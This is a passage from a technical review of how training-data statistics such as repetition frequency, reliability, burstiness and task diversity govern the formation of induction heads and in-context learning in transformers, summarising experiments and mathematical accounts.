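which Aoyama and colleagues use as the boundary between data that produce induction heads and data that do not. At a frequency of 0.9, the boundary lies at a reliability of 0.16. At a frequency of 0.1 it lies at 0.37, and at 0.01 it lies at 0.89. If the frequency halves, the reliability has to rise by only about 30% to compensate. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. For example, heads did form at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, which is slightly below the curve.

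### Why counting repetitions is not enough

Two of the 60 settings show the importance of reliability. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, about 3.2 of the last 32 tokens should be recurrences, and an earlier successor should follow about 2.9 of them. With the values swapped, about 28.8 should be recurrences, but an earlier successor should still follow only about 2.9. Induction heads formed only in the first setting, even though the expected number of repeated pairs is the same in both. In the second, a model that applied the induction rule would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

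This comparison is flawed, however, because the two settings probably do not produce equal numbers of repeated pairs. When the published sampling procedure copies an earlier pair, the second token of the pair is itself a recurrence, so the procedure may copy again. At a reliability of 0.9, the copied stretches become long. The sampling probabilities imply about 13 repeated pairs per sequence in the first setting and about 3 in the second.

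Another pair of settings supports the same conclusion without this problem. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, where each sequence has only about one repeated pair, whether calculated from the intended rates or from the procedure itself. They did not form at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, where each sequence has about three. More repeated pairs therefore do not guarantee an induction head. Aoyama and colleagues report repeat runs with different random seeds only for natural text, so it is unclear how much the result for a single setting might vary.

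Counting examples of repetition in a corpus would miss cases where text recurs but is followed by something new. These cases are counterexamples to the induction rule, and training on them pushes the model away from copying.

Scores for individual examples could still capture this if they can be negative. Suppose that each repeated pair scores $+1$ and each recurrence with a new successor scores $-c$. The total score per token is then

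$$P_A\left[P_B - c\,(1-P_B)\right]$$

With $c = 0.15$, requiring this total to exceed about 0.028 gives a boundary close to the fitted one at frequencies of 0.1 and above. The match is poor for rarer recurrences. At a frequency of 0.01, no reliability is high enough to reach the required total, whereas the fitted boundary is at a reliability of 0.89.

A single sequence can show both where the induction rule succeeds and where it fails, so methods that score examples can detect how reliable the rule is. But looking only at the highest-scoring documents will reveal the repetitions and miss the counterexamples. Adding up signed scores may also place a dataset on the correct side of the boundary without predicting how strong the head will be, because the strength changes quickly near the boundary and slowly elsewhere.

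### Averages and real text

The fitted boundary does not carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. At that frequency, the boundary implies that induction heads need a reliability of about 0.30 to form, yet models with a 64-token context formed them when trained on this text.

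A likely reason is that natural repetition is uneven. A surname is highly predictable when its first name recurs, but the word after "the" usually changes. In the generated text, repetition was equally reliable for every token, and the researchers leave open whether this imitates language reasonably well. If a minority of very reliable tokens is enough to produce an induction head, one would have to measure how reliability varies between tokens rather than its average over all of them. The difference in vocabulary size, 10,000 tokens against about 50,000, may also contribute.

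Frequency and reliability both vary considerably with the corpus. The Pile, which mixes many kinds of documents, has an average frequency of 0.34 and a reliability of 0.35 in passages of the same length. Its reliability is about five times that of the web text, which puts it above the boundary.

### Word frequencies and categories

Aoyama and colleagues also asked whether anything besides repetition matters. They constructed nine artificial languages, each defined by a table of the probabilities that one word follows another. The languages combined three distributions of overall word frequency (Zipfian, Gaussian and uniform) with three kinds of word order. In the first kind, the next word depended on the current word, and words fell into categories with similar successors. The second kind had this dependence but no categories. In the third, the next word did not depend on the current word.

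When frequency and reliability were both 0.1, no language produced induction heads. When both were 0.9, all six languages with dependence between neighbouring words produced them, regardless of their word frequencies or whether they had categories. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only the language with Zipfian frequencies, dependence and categories produced them.

Chan and colleagues had found the skew of word frequencies very important for labelling characters. It thus affected induction heads only when repetition was barely sufficient, where it could determine whether a head formed. Skew is measured across sequences, so in these cases two corpora with the same repetition inside each sequence could give different results. This finding comes from one language in one setting.

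No model trained on any of the three languages without dependence between words developed a head with a high prefix-matching score, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. But other measures, such as how often the model completed a repeated pair correctly, did show copying. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain the discrepancy and suggest that these models may copy by a different mechanism.

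Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested similar properties on natural video data in *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos*. They trained models to describe a video clip after seeing 16 other clips with descriptions. They removed burstiness by choosing the 16 clips at random, rather than choosing ones that shared an action or an object with the clip to be described. They reduced the skew in how often actions appeared by keeping only the 500 or 100 most common actions, and they replaced varied wording with standard verbs and nouns. Each property contributed to in-context learning to some degree. But removing the rare actions also reduces the number of different actions, so that comparison does not separate the effect of skew from the effect of variety. The models also contained a language model that other researchers had already trained on text, and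 Yu and colleagues did not alter that text.

### The onset also depends on the training procedure

The formula in the first section gave the number of tokens a model reads before induction heads appear. Aoyama and colleagues originally fitted it to the number of updates, that is, adjustments of the weights:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is again the number of sequences per update and $C$ the number of tokens per sequence. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a batch of 16, the denominator is $2.79 \times 73.5$, and the formula predicts about 2,800 updates. With a batch of 512 it is $10.06 \times 73.5$, and the prediction is about 780. In runs with three random seeds, the averages were about 3,200 and 810.

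Each update averages the corrections from all the sequences in the batch. A larger batch makes the correction more accurate, but the weights still change once per batch, and doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed by only 23%. The model with the larger batch therefore forms induction heads after fewer updates, but by then it has trained on about nine times as much text. The number of repeated pairs a model needs before it forms induction heads is not fixed.

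This also complicates the search for responsible documents, because a document the model reads after the onset can't have contributed to it. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 46,000 of them before the predicted onset with the smaller batch and about 410,000 with the larger one. The two batch sizes would therefore give very different lists of candidates from the same corpus, even if the resulting heads worked in the same way.

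The formula has no term for the training text, but the text may still affect timing. The researchers fitted the formula to 35 models, 29 of which they had trained themselves on the same web text. The other six were trained on the Pile and all had the same batch and context sizes. The fit therefore provides little evidence about how the onset would change with a different corpus.

Context size is also partly a property of the data. In the web text, average reliability rises from 0.07 in 64-token passages to 0.14 in 1,024-token passages, because a longer passage contains more earlier pairs that could recur. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Some results suggest that very long contexts may delay their onset, perhaps because the model has to find the matching token among more candidates. The formula may therefore fail for contexts much longer than those used to fit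 it.

### Removing looser parallels

An earlier part of a text can help predict a later part even without exact repetition. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of phrases in the same context that follow a similar template. One of their examples contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases end with a year after similar words, but the years differ. This resembles a few-shot prompt, where the examples have different answers but follow the same pattern.

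Such pairs are too varied to find by matching words, so Chen and colleagues used the training process itself. They took a trained model with weights $w$ and trained it for one step on the last token $x_f$ of the earlier phrase, given the words $c_f$ before it. This produced slightly different weights $w_f$. They then measured how much the step improved the model's prediction of the last token $x_l$ of the later phrase, given its own preceding words $c_l$:

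$$\log\frac{p_{w_f}(x_l \mid c_l)}{p_{w}(x_l \mid c_l)}$$

A large improvement in the model's prediction of one phrase after a training step on another suggests that the phrases share a pattern. For a small step, the improvement is approximately the step size times the dot product of the two phrases' gradients, which is close to an influence function without the inverse Hessian. The researchers thus defined a property of the text using an attribution score between two phrases. The score depends on the model used to compute it, which was the smallest version of GPT-2. To save computation, they trained on 128 earlier tokens at a time. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.71 with those from training on each phrase separately.

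The two phrases in a detected pair were on average 343 tokens apart. The pairs included exact repetitions, synonyms, similar formatting, and associations that require knowledge, such as basketball players followed by their positions.

Chen and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 5% to 20% and replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one. They continued training four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text. For comparison, they trained other copies on the original text and on text with the same number of tokens replaced at random positions. They tested the models on nine simple few-shot tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying a phrase.

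Corrupting the parallel structures reduced few-shot accuracy, measured above chance, by an average of 51.1% compared with training on the original text. Corrupting random tokens reduced it by 1.5%. The effect of corrupting parallel structures was smaller in larger models: accuracy fell by about 52% in the model with 345 million weights and by 37% to 38% in the two largest. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task, those trained on the two kinds of corrupted text performed about equally well. The models trained without intact parallel structures could therefore still learn the tasks, but were worse at learning them from the prompt.

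Neither exact repetition nor long-range dependence in general can explain the whole effect. When the researchers spared phrase pairs that ended in the same two tokens, corrupting the remaining parallel structures still reduced accuracy by 37.9%. Accuracy on the copying task fell by 81.8%, although the text still contained its exact repetitions. Corrupting tokens that depended on distant context but did not belong to a parallel structure reduced average accuracy by only 17.5%.

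The main limitation is that the models had already learned from ordinary text. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to train models from scratch, and they chose random replacements so that the models would unlearn what they knew. Putting a random token where a pattern should continue removes an example of the pattern and adds a counterexample, so the corruption also lowers reliability, in the sense used for the previous experiments. The results therefore show that training on corrupted text can destroy much of a model's few-shot ability, but not that a new model would fail to acquire the ability if parallel structures were merely absent.

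### Withholding the reward for copying

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on uncorrupted text. During training, they ignored the model's prediction wherever the current token and the next one had already occurred as a pair in the context. These repetitions stayed in the model's input, but how well it predicted them did not affect its weights. The researchers call the method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

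The main models had a billion weights and were trained on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. The rule removed the training signal from 31.7% of those tokens, which indicates how much of this corpus a model could predict by copying.

The method strongly suppressed copying. After 5,000 updates, an ordinary model completed repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, while the Hapax model reached 13.3%. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so the effect came from the choice of ignored tokens, not their number. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was still 66% below the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

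This experiment is a useful variation on the fixed-content test because both models read identical documents, so a list of those documents could not predict the difference between the models. Signed scores for individual tokens might predict it, since the researchers chose the ignored tokens by a rule that applies within each sequence.

Removing the reward for copying also penalizes copying. The rule excludes a position if the next token has already followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. At the remaining positions where the current token has occurred before, copying therefore always fails, and reliability is zero. This may explain why six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model.

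Some prefix matching still survived. This may be because random initial weights give some later heads a slight tendency to match prefixes once previous-token heads have formed. Training can produce previous-token heads without any reward for copying, since they are useful for other purposes, such as joining word fragments. To test this explanation, Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, still random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three strongest prefix-matching heads in the finished Hapax model were among those whose scores increased.

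The researchers next tested 34 few-shot tasks in which the model must produce an answer instead of choosing a word from the question, such as naming a country's capital. Each prompt contained five solved examples. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one may appear among the examples by chance. The researchers excluded these cases in a second version of the test. They also trained a stricter model, which ignored pairs of similar tokens as well as identical ones.

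| Training signal | Tokens ignored | Accuracy, usual prompts | Accuracy, correct answer absent from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | none | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| Without exact repeated pairs | 31.7% | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| Without similar pairs either | 52.5% | 10.9% | 12.8% |

On the usual prompts, suppressing exact copying made almost no difference to average performance. When the answer was absent from the examples, the Hapax model did better than the ordinary one. In labelling the sentiment of a sentence, which model did better depended on the prompts. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the correct label was absent from the examples, so it had mostly been copying labels. The Hapax model's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8%.

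The second test favours a model that has learned to avoid repetition, because repeating an answer from the examples is always wrong. The Hapax model's advantage on it is therefore not good evidence that suppressing induction heads improves few-shot learning. Tasks in which the correct answer rarely appears among the examples allow a fairer comparison, because both versions of the test give nearly the same result. In four such tasks about word forms and meanings, such as forming plurals, the Hapax model scored 39.8% and the ordinary model 30.3%. The Hapax model may still have benefited from avoiding wrong copies, but it clearly had not lost the ability to learn from examples. A comparison of models with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results.

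### Do induction heads and few-shot learning have the same cause?

These results fit with evidence about which heads a trained model uses. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models of up to 7 billion weights. A function vector head carries information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer revealed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

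Disabling function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads. Some heads score fairly high as both kinds, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment while leaving the strongest heads of the other kind untouched. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads still reduced it greatly. In their smallest model, with 70 million weights, the two kinds mattered about equally. This may be why induction heads appear more important in experiments on very small networks.

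The opposite was true for the other measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, disabling induction heads affected this difference more than disabling function vector heads did, although the two effects were closer in size in larger models.

Şahin and colleagues found a matching result during training. In the ordinary model, the difference in loss increased suddenly when induction heads formed, as Olsson and colleagues had observed. When they measured it only at tokens that the model could not predict by copying, the sudden increase disappeared, and the Hapax model did at least as well. The coincidence that Olsson and colleagues noticed may therefore occur largely because ordinary text contains so many repeated pairs. When a model learns to copy, it suddenly improves on all of them, but it may not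 improve at other uses of the context.

Induction heads could still matter indirectly, as a stage in the development of function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt studied the Pythia models, whose developers published many intermediate versions. They found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training updates and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but no function vector heads turned into induction heads. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn function vector heads, and proposed testing this by removing induction heads during training.

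The Hapax experiment comes close to such a test. Function vector heads still developed, and few-shot ability depended on them as usual. When the correct answer was absent from the examples, few-shot accuracy also began to rise at about the same time in both models. Few-shot learning at this scale therefore does not require induction heads to form suddenly and strongly. Some copying remained, however, so weak induction heads might be enough to start the process. Training also ended after 19,900 updates, not long after the point in training at which function vector heads appeared in the Pythia models.

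The experiments suggest that the two abilities depend on different statistics. When exact pairs recur reliably, models develop induction heads and gain much of the improvement in loss over a long context. Few-shot learning seems to depend more on looser parallels, since corrupting those parallels greatly impaired it even when exact repetitions remained, whereas removing the reward for exact repetition did it little harm.

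The evidence about looser parallels is the weaker part of this explanation. The stricter Hapax model, which also ignored similar pairs, had lower average accuracy than the ordinary model on both versions of the test. That would be expected if looser parallels matter, but the model also learned from fewer than half of the tokens, and Şahin and colleagues did not train a control that ignored the same number of tokens at random. Chen and colleagues had a random control, but their models had learned to use parallels before the experiment began.

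## Mathematical accounts of how data statistics drive learning

Experiments can show that a statistic of the training data affects what a network learns, but they don't explain why the statistic should matter more than the examples behind it. Part of the explanation lies in how training works. Each adjustment of the weights follows the average gradient of the loss over a batch of sequences. With large random batches, this average is close to the population gradient, which is the average over every sequence that the data source could produce:

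$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_W \mathcal{L}] = \sum_x p(x)\,\nabla_W \mathcal{L}(x;W)$$

Here $W$ denotes the weights and $p(x)$ the probability of sequence $x$. If many different sequences have similar gradients, it matters little which of them the network is trained on. When the data source also has a symmetry, researchers can work out which features of the data remain in the average and which cancel.

### Interchangeable tokens

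*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes tasks in which a transformer predicts a token from a list of short blocks of tokens. In the simplest case, the blocks are pairs, the last pair is missing its second token, and the model has to find the same pair earlier in the list to predict that token. Induction heads solve this task. The solution does not depend on which tokens appear, since the same procedure completes *a b ... a* with *b* and *u v ... u* with *v*.

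The researchers assume that the data source has the same symmetry between tokens. Common tokens come in fixed pairs that usually occur together, and swapping one pair for another throughout a sequence gives an equally likely sequence. Training on *a b ... a* may push the weights towards linking *a* with *b*, but the relabelled sequence *u v ... u* pushes them equally hard towards linking *u* with *v*. If the weights don't already favour one pair, the population gradient can't favour one either.

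This greatly limits what the network can learn. A table of weights with one entry for every ordered pair of 16 common tokens has 256 entries. By symmetry, the population gradient can have only three independent values, one for the 16 entries that link a token to itself, one for the 16 that link a token to its usual partner, and one for the remaining 224. The researchers also assume that the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, average to zero, which eliminates the third value. The network can therefore learn only two operations, keeping a token and replacing it with its usual partner.

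A similar argument applies to positions. Each block has a random offset, as though an unknown number of irrelevant words separated it from the next one. The distance between blocks therefore carries no information, and a head can learn to attend only to the token at a fixed distance within a block, such as one token back.

Musat and colleagues prove that if the weights are a combination of these elementary operations, the population gradient is too, so training never leaves this set of combinations. For a transformer with two attention-only layers of one head each, the set has 28 dimensions. They trained such a network, which had about 50,000 learnable weights, and found that only four of the 28 directions grew appreciably:

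- $\alpha$ makes the first head attend to the previous token.
- $\beta$ makes the second head look for the current token among those that the first head recorded.
- $\gamma$ makes the output layer copy the token that the second head retrieved.
- $\delta$ makes the output layer replace the current token with its usual partner.

$\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ form the induction circuit, while $\delta$ stores associations. The researchers confirmed these roles by removing all but chosen directions from the trained network.

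| Directions kept | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| whole network | 77% | 22% |
| $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ | 75% | 10% |
| $\delta$ | 1% | 99% |
| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | 0% | 6% |
| $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ | 5% | 0% |
| $\beta$ and $\gamma$ | 3% | 0% |

The induction circuit needs all three of its parts. The stored associations were almost perfect on their own but rarely determined the whole network's output. This suggests that the induction circuit overrode them even when the correct answer was absent from the context. These results come from a single run.

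The induction circuit contains no information about any particular token. The stored associations do, because the map that $\delta$ multiplies specifies which tokens are partners in the data. Even in this idealised setting, the content of the examples determines what the network memorises, while the statistics determine how strongly it relies on memory and on context.

### Stored associations weaken the push towards induction

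The network usually learns $\delta$ first, because it is a single step that is enough to answer many queries. Musat and colleagues calculate how this affects the induction circuit. Let $f_r$ be the proportion of rare tokens, which they assume never appear in more than one sequence, so the network can't memorise their partners. Let $f_v$ be the proportion of cases in which a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner, as when "Alan" is followed by "Baker" instead of "Turing". The context contains the right answer in every case.

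Stored associations answer a proportion $(1-f_r)(1-f_v)$ of the queries correctly. The rest make up $f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$, and this is the factor by which the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks once the associations are in place:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\text{ICL}}\mathcal{L}(W+W_{\text{IWL}})\right] \approx \big(f_r+(1-f_r)f_v\big)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\text{ICL}}\mathcal{L}(W)\right]$$

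In Theorem 2 of the paper, $W$ is a network without stored associations, $W_{\text{IWL}}$ is the part that stores them, and $\nabla_{\text{ICL}}$ is the gradient along the induction circuit.

The proof starts from the gradient for a single sequence, which along the induction circuit equals $(p-y)^\top J$. The vector $p$ contains the probability that the model gives to each token, and $y$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, so $p-y$ is the prediction error. $J$ is how much each token's score would change if the circuit became slightly stronger. Stored associations change $p$ but not $J$. If the stored associations give the right answer, the error is close to zero and so is the gradient. If the query is rare, they have no effect and the gradient stays the same. If the query's usual partner is the wrong answer, they raise that token's probability, but strengthening the induction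 circuit would barely change its score, so the gradient along the circuit stays almost the same.

If 10% of tokens are rare and common tokens have an unusual successor 10% of the time, the factor is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, so the push towards the induction circuit falls to about a fifth of its original size. With 40% rare tokens, the factor is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.46$, which makes the push about 2.4 times as strong as with 10%. Keeping rare tokens at 10% and raising the proportion of unusual successors to 40% also gives 0.46. Rarity and ambiguity have the same effect in this theory because both produce queries whose successors can't be predicted from stored associations. Chan and colleagues had found that both promote in-context learning in the character experiments.

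$f_r$ and $f_v$ are properties measured across sequences, but they affect how much a single sequence strengthens the induction circuit because they determine what the network has already learned from other sequences. A sequence with a common pair contributes fully until the network has memorised the pair, and almost nothing afterwards.

The factor does not predict how long the induction head takes to form. The gradient's reduction to 19% begins only once the associations are in place, so formation does not necessarily take five times as long. The researchers conclude only that the delay grows as either proportion falls.

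The formula is also exact only in the limit of a very large vocabulary and very strong stored associations, and it assumes that the usual partner of the queried token does not appear elsewhere in the context. Dropping this assumption adds an error of order $n(1-f_r)/|\mathcal{V}^c|$, where $n$ is the number of pairs in the context and $|\mathcal{V}^c|$ is the number of common tokens. The experiment used four pairs and 16 common tokens, so with 10% rare tokens the error would be of order $4 \times 0.9/16 \approx 0.23$, about as large as the predicted factor of 0.19. With the 90% rare tokens that the experiment used, the error is only about 0.025. In small tasks with few rare tokens, the formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

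### Burstiness multiplies the push

Burstiness enters the equations differently. Musat and colleagues define $b$ as the number of times the relevant pair appears in the context, and their Theorem 3 states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{b}\left[\nabla_{\text{ICL}}\mathcal{L}(W)\right] = b\;\mathbb{E}_{1}\left[\nabla_{\text{ICL}}\mathcal{L}(W)\right]\left(1+O(b/n)\right)$$

where the subscripts give the burstiness of the data. At first the query spreads its attention over all $n$ pairs in the context. Every copy of the relevant pair pushes the weights in the same direction, while the irrelevant pairs, or distractors, push in random directions that cancel on average. Two copies therefore push about twice as hard as one. The correction term arises because all the pairs compete for the same attention, and it is small only when distractors greatly outnumber the copies.

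The two theorems can be combined by multiplying their factors. If 10% of tokens are rare and 10% of successors are unusual, doubling the burstiness raises the product from 0.19 to 0.38, nearly as much as raising the proportion of rare tokens to 40% would. Burstiness within sequences can therefore compensate for a lack of rare tokens across the data.

Other work supports the direction of this result. Musat and colleagues cite a study by Zucchet and colleagues (2025), *The Emergence of Sparse Attention*, which found that burstiness speeds up the emergence of sparse attention in single-layer transformers. Sparse attention is concentrated on a few positions, as in an induction head. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a related task in which networks usually memorise item-label pairs before they learn to use the context. When a quarter of the sequences were bursty, increasing the number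 of copies in those sequences tended to make the networks skip the memorising phase.

Applying the theorem to the experiments in detail is harder. In the bursty sequences of Chan and colleagues, the relevant character takes up three of only eight places, so distractors do not dominate and the push need not be three times as strong. The theorem also covers only reliable repetition, in which every earlier copy of the queried token is followed by the correct answer. Aoyama and colleagues say that burstiness in the character experiments increases both frequency and reliability, but they also trained models on text where tokens recurred often and the induction rule usually failed. A theory of such text would need a term for recurrences that push the network away from copying.

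### Why the induction head appears suddenly

A larger gradient would explain faster learning, but not the long plateau and sudden drop in loss that researchers observe. Reddy derived a simple formula for the loss that reproduces this pattern. It has three adjustable parameters, which correspond to the $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ above and are written with the same letters here. With $N$ item-label pairs in the context, $R$ labels in the whole dataset and one copy of the relevant class, the loss is

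$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(R-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z=\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\gamma,\qquad z'=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,\gamma,\qquad y=\beta\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N}$$

The quantity $z$ is how far the correct label's score exceeds the scores of the other labels in the context, and $z'$ is how far it exceeds the scores of labels outside the context. The match between the query and the correct label has strength $y$, which depends on $\beta$, the second layer's tendency to match items, and on $\alpha$, the first layer's tendency to attend to the previous token.

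All three parameters start at zero. The network then has no preference among the labels, and its loss is $\log R$, or 3.47 for 32 labels. At this point the slope of the loss is zero for both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. There is no benefit in finding the right label if the output layer can't yet use it, and none in recording the previous token if the second layer doesn't look for it. Only $\gamma$ has a slope,

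$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\gamma}=-\frac{R-N}{R\,(2N+1)}$$

which is $-0.044$ for 32 labels and eight pairs. The network slowly learns to prefer labels in the context over those outside it, and its loss falls towards $\log 8 = 2.08$, the loss from guessing among the eight. As $\gamma$ grows, it becomes useful to increase $\beta$, and then $\alpha$. Each of these increases makes the others more useful, so the loss falls abruptly.

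This explains why most of the networks in the earlier experiment failed when every context contained every label. In that case $R=N$, so the slope for $\gamma$ is also zero. The starting point becomes a saddle point, which is flat but has downhill paths in different directions. One path leads to the induction head, and another to a worse solution. The number of labels in the dataset appears directly in the equation for learning.

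Reddy chose the form of the loss to capture the essential operations and did not derive it from a full transformer. The model also ignores random variation between batches and treats all labels as statistically identical. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* later gave a theoretical justification for how gradient descent learns the same three parameters.

That paper also showed that longer contexts slow the emergence of induction heads, which agrees with the slope above, where $2N+1$ is in the denominator. In the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to language models, however, longer contexts reduce the number of updates needed. The two results may be compatible. Reddy's network makes one prediction per sequence, so a longer context only adds distractors. A language model predicts every token, and a longer passage gives it more predictions to learn from and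 more repetitions.

### A race between memorising and using the context

In Theorem 2, rare tokens can never be memorised, but real datasets are finite, and a network trained for long enough may memorise even the rare items. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied how this affects learning in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. Their dataset contains $K$ random items, each with a fixed label of $+1$ or $-1$. Each context contains 100 items with their labels, and the network has to label a repeat of one of them. Each item and its label form a single token, so the network needs only one attention layer and no previous-token head. The results therefore concern in-context learning more generally rather than the two-layer induction circuit.

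The network memorised the labels and did not learn to use the context when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items, but with far more it learned in context and memorised almost nothing. Nguyen and Reddy argue that the two abilities develop in largely separate parts of their network, and that the outcome depends on which develops faster, not on whether the network runs out of capacity to memorise. They allow that limited capacity could be the deciding factor in other architectures.

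In their simplified model, the network adds the output of a memorising part to that of an attention head. The head has two parameters: $\beta$, the strength with which it matches items, and $w$, the weight it gives to the label it finds. Early in training, they change according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2 w\right),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the context. The quantity $c_1$ is the average probability that the memorising part alone gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$, which lies between 0 and 1, also depends only on the memorising part. At the start, the network guesses and $c_1$ is 0.5. If the memorising part comes to give every correct label a probability of 90%, $c_1$ falls to 0.1 and the attention head learns at about a fifth of the speed. If the memorising part becomes perfect first, the head stops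 learning altogether.

The number of items does not appear in these equations, but it matters because a network takes longer to memorise a larger dataset. This keeps $c_1$ high for longer and gives the attention head more time to develop. The attention head does not slow memorisation until in-context learning has suddenly appeared, because it contributes so little to the loss early in training.

Like the factor in Theorem 2, $c_1$ measures how much error remains after the network has used its memory. But Theorem 2 assumes that memorisation is complete for common tokens and impossible for rare ones, whereas $c_1$ changes during training and can eventually reach zero. The effect of a statistic such as the number of items therefore depends on how long the network trains and how fast it memorises.

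The equations also show that the balance of labels within each context matters. When the labels are random, one is usually slightly more common than the other. If 55 of the 100 items have the label $+1$, the query has that label 55% of the time. The network can therefore beat chance by predicting the majority label, which pushes $w$ upwards and leads to in-context learning. If every context contains exactly 50 of each label, this early advantage disappears, the starting point is a saddle point, and in-context learning may never appear. As in Reddy's earlier model, the network reaches the full solution through a crude one that works only for some distributions of labels.

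The theory also offers an explanation of why in-context learning fades. The memorising part keeps improving slowly, and once it can answer every query, the loss no longer sustains the attention head. A penalty on large weights then shrinks the head's weights. In these experiments, fading occurred when the penalty was heavier on the attention weights than on the memorising part. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that a moderate penalty could prevent fading, so the effect probably depends on which weights the penalty restrains most.

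### Predicting the strategy from task diversity and training time

Wurgaft and colleagues predict the outcome of this competition without tracking the weights. They compare a network's predictions with those of a memorising predictor and a generalising predictor, which in linear regression are the pool predictor and ridge regression. Another of their tasks uses $D$ urns with different proportions of coloured balls. Given some balls from an unknown urn, the memorising predictor infers which of the $D$ urns they probably came from, while the generalising predictor estimates the urn's proportions mainly from the balls themselves.

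To locate a network between the two, the researchers calculate

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

where $h$, $M$ and $G$ are the predictions of the network, the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor, and $d$ is the distance between two sets of predictions. The result is 0 if the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one. In all three of their tasks (urns, linear regression and the labelling task of Nguyen and Reddy), plotting this value against the number of tasks and the amount of training gave two clear regions, one for each strategy.

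Their theory models the network's output as an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by each predictor's estimated probability. Memorising fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it requires storing every task. If there are many tasks, the simpler generalising predictor gets more weight early in training. As training continues, the better fit of memorising counts for more and can eventually outweigh its complexity. This explains why a network trained on a moderate number of tasks first generalises and later reverts to memorised tasks. With three fitted parameters, the theory predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions not used for fitting.

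The theory describes what a network does but not how gradient descent produces that behaviour. It still supports the statistical explanation, because it predicted which strategy the network would use from only the number of tasks and the length of training. The particular tasks still affect what a memorising network predicts, since it models every new urn as a mixture of the urns it was trained on.

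### What the assumptions leave out

These theories aren't independent evidence that particular documents are unimportant in a real corpus. Musat and colleagues assume that tokens are interchangeable and then average over all possible sequences, which removes the identity of the examples before the analysis begins. They prove that if examples differ only in ways that don't matter to the task, a few statistics determine the average direction of learning.

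The words of a natural language are not interchangeable. "The" and "Dursley", for example, differ in frequency, in what can follow them and in how reliably they repeat. The researchers extend their method to more complicated relations between tokens, which shows what happens as the symmetry weakens. The table of token links has as many independent values as there are kinds of token pair. If partners are in no particular order, there are two values once the embeddings average to zero. If each pair has a first and a second member, there are five. If no two tokens are interchangeable, every ordered pair is its own kind, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion values. The theorem then no longer simplifies anything, and the "statistics" it allows amount to a detailed description of the language.

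Real tokens may still be similar enough for the simple theory to be a good approximation. Experiments can test this. For example, Aoyama and colleagues generated text that reproduced the uneven word pairs of English, and models trained on it still formed induction heads. A small set of statistics may predict one mechanism even if it doesn't describe English perfectly.

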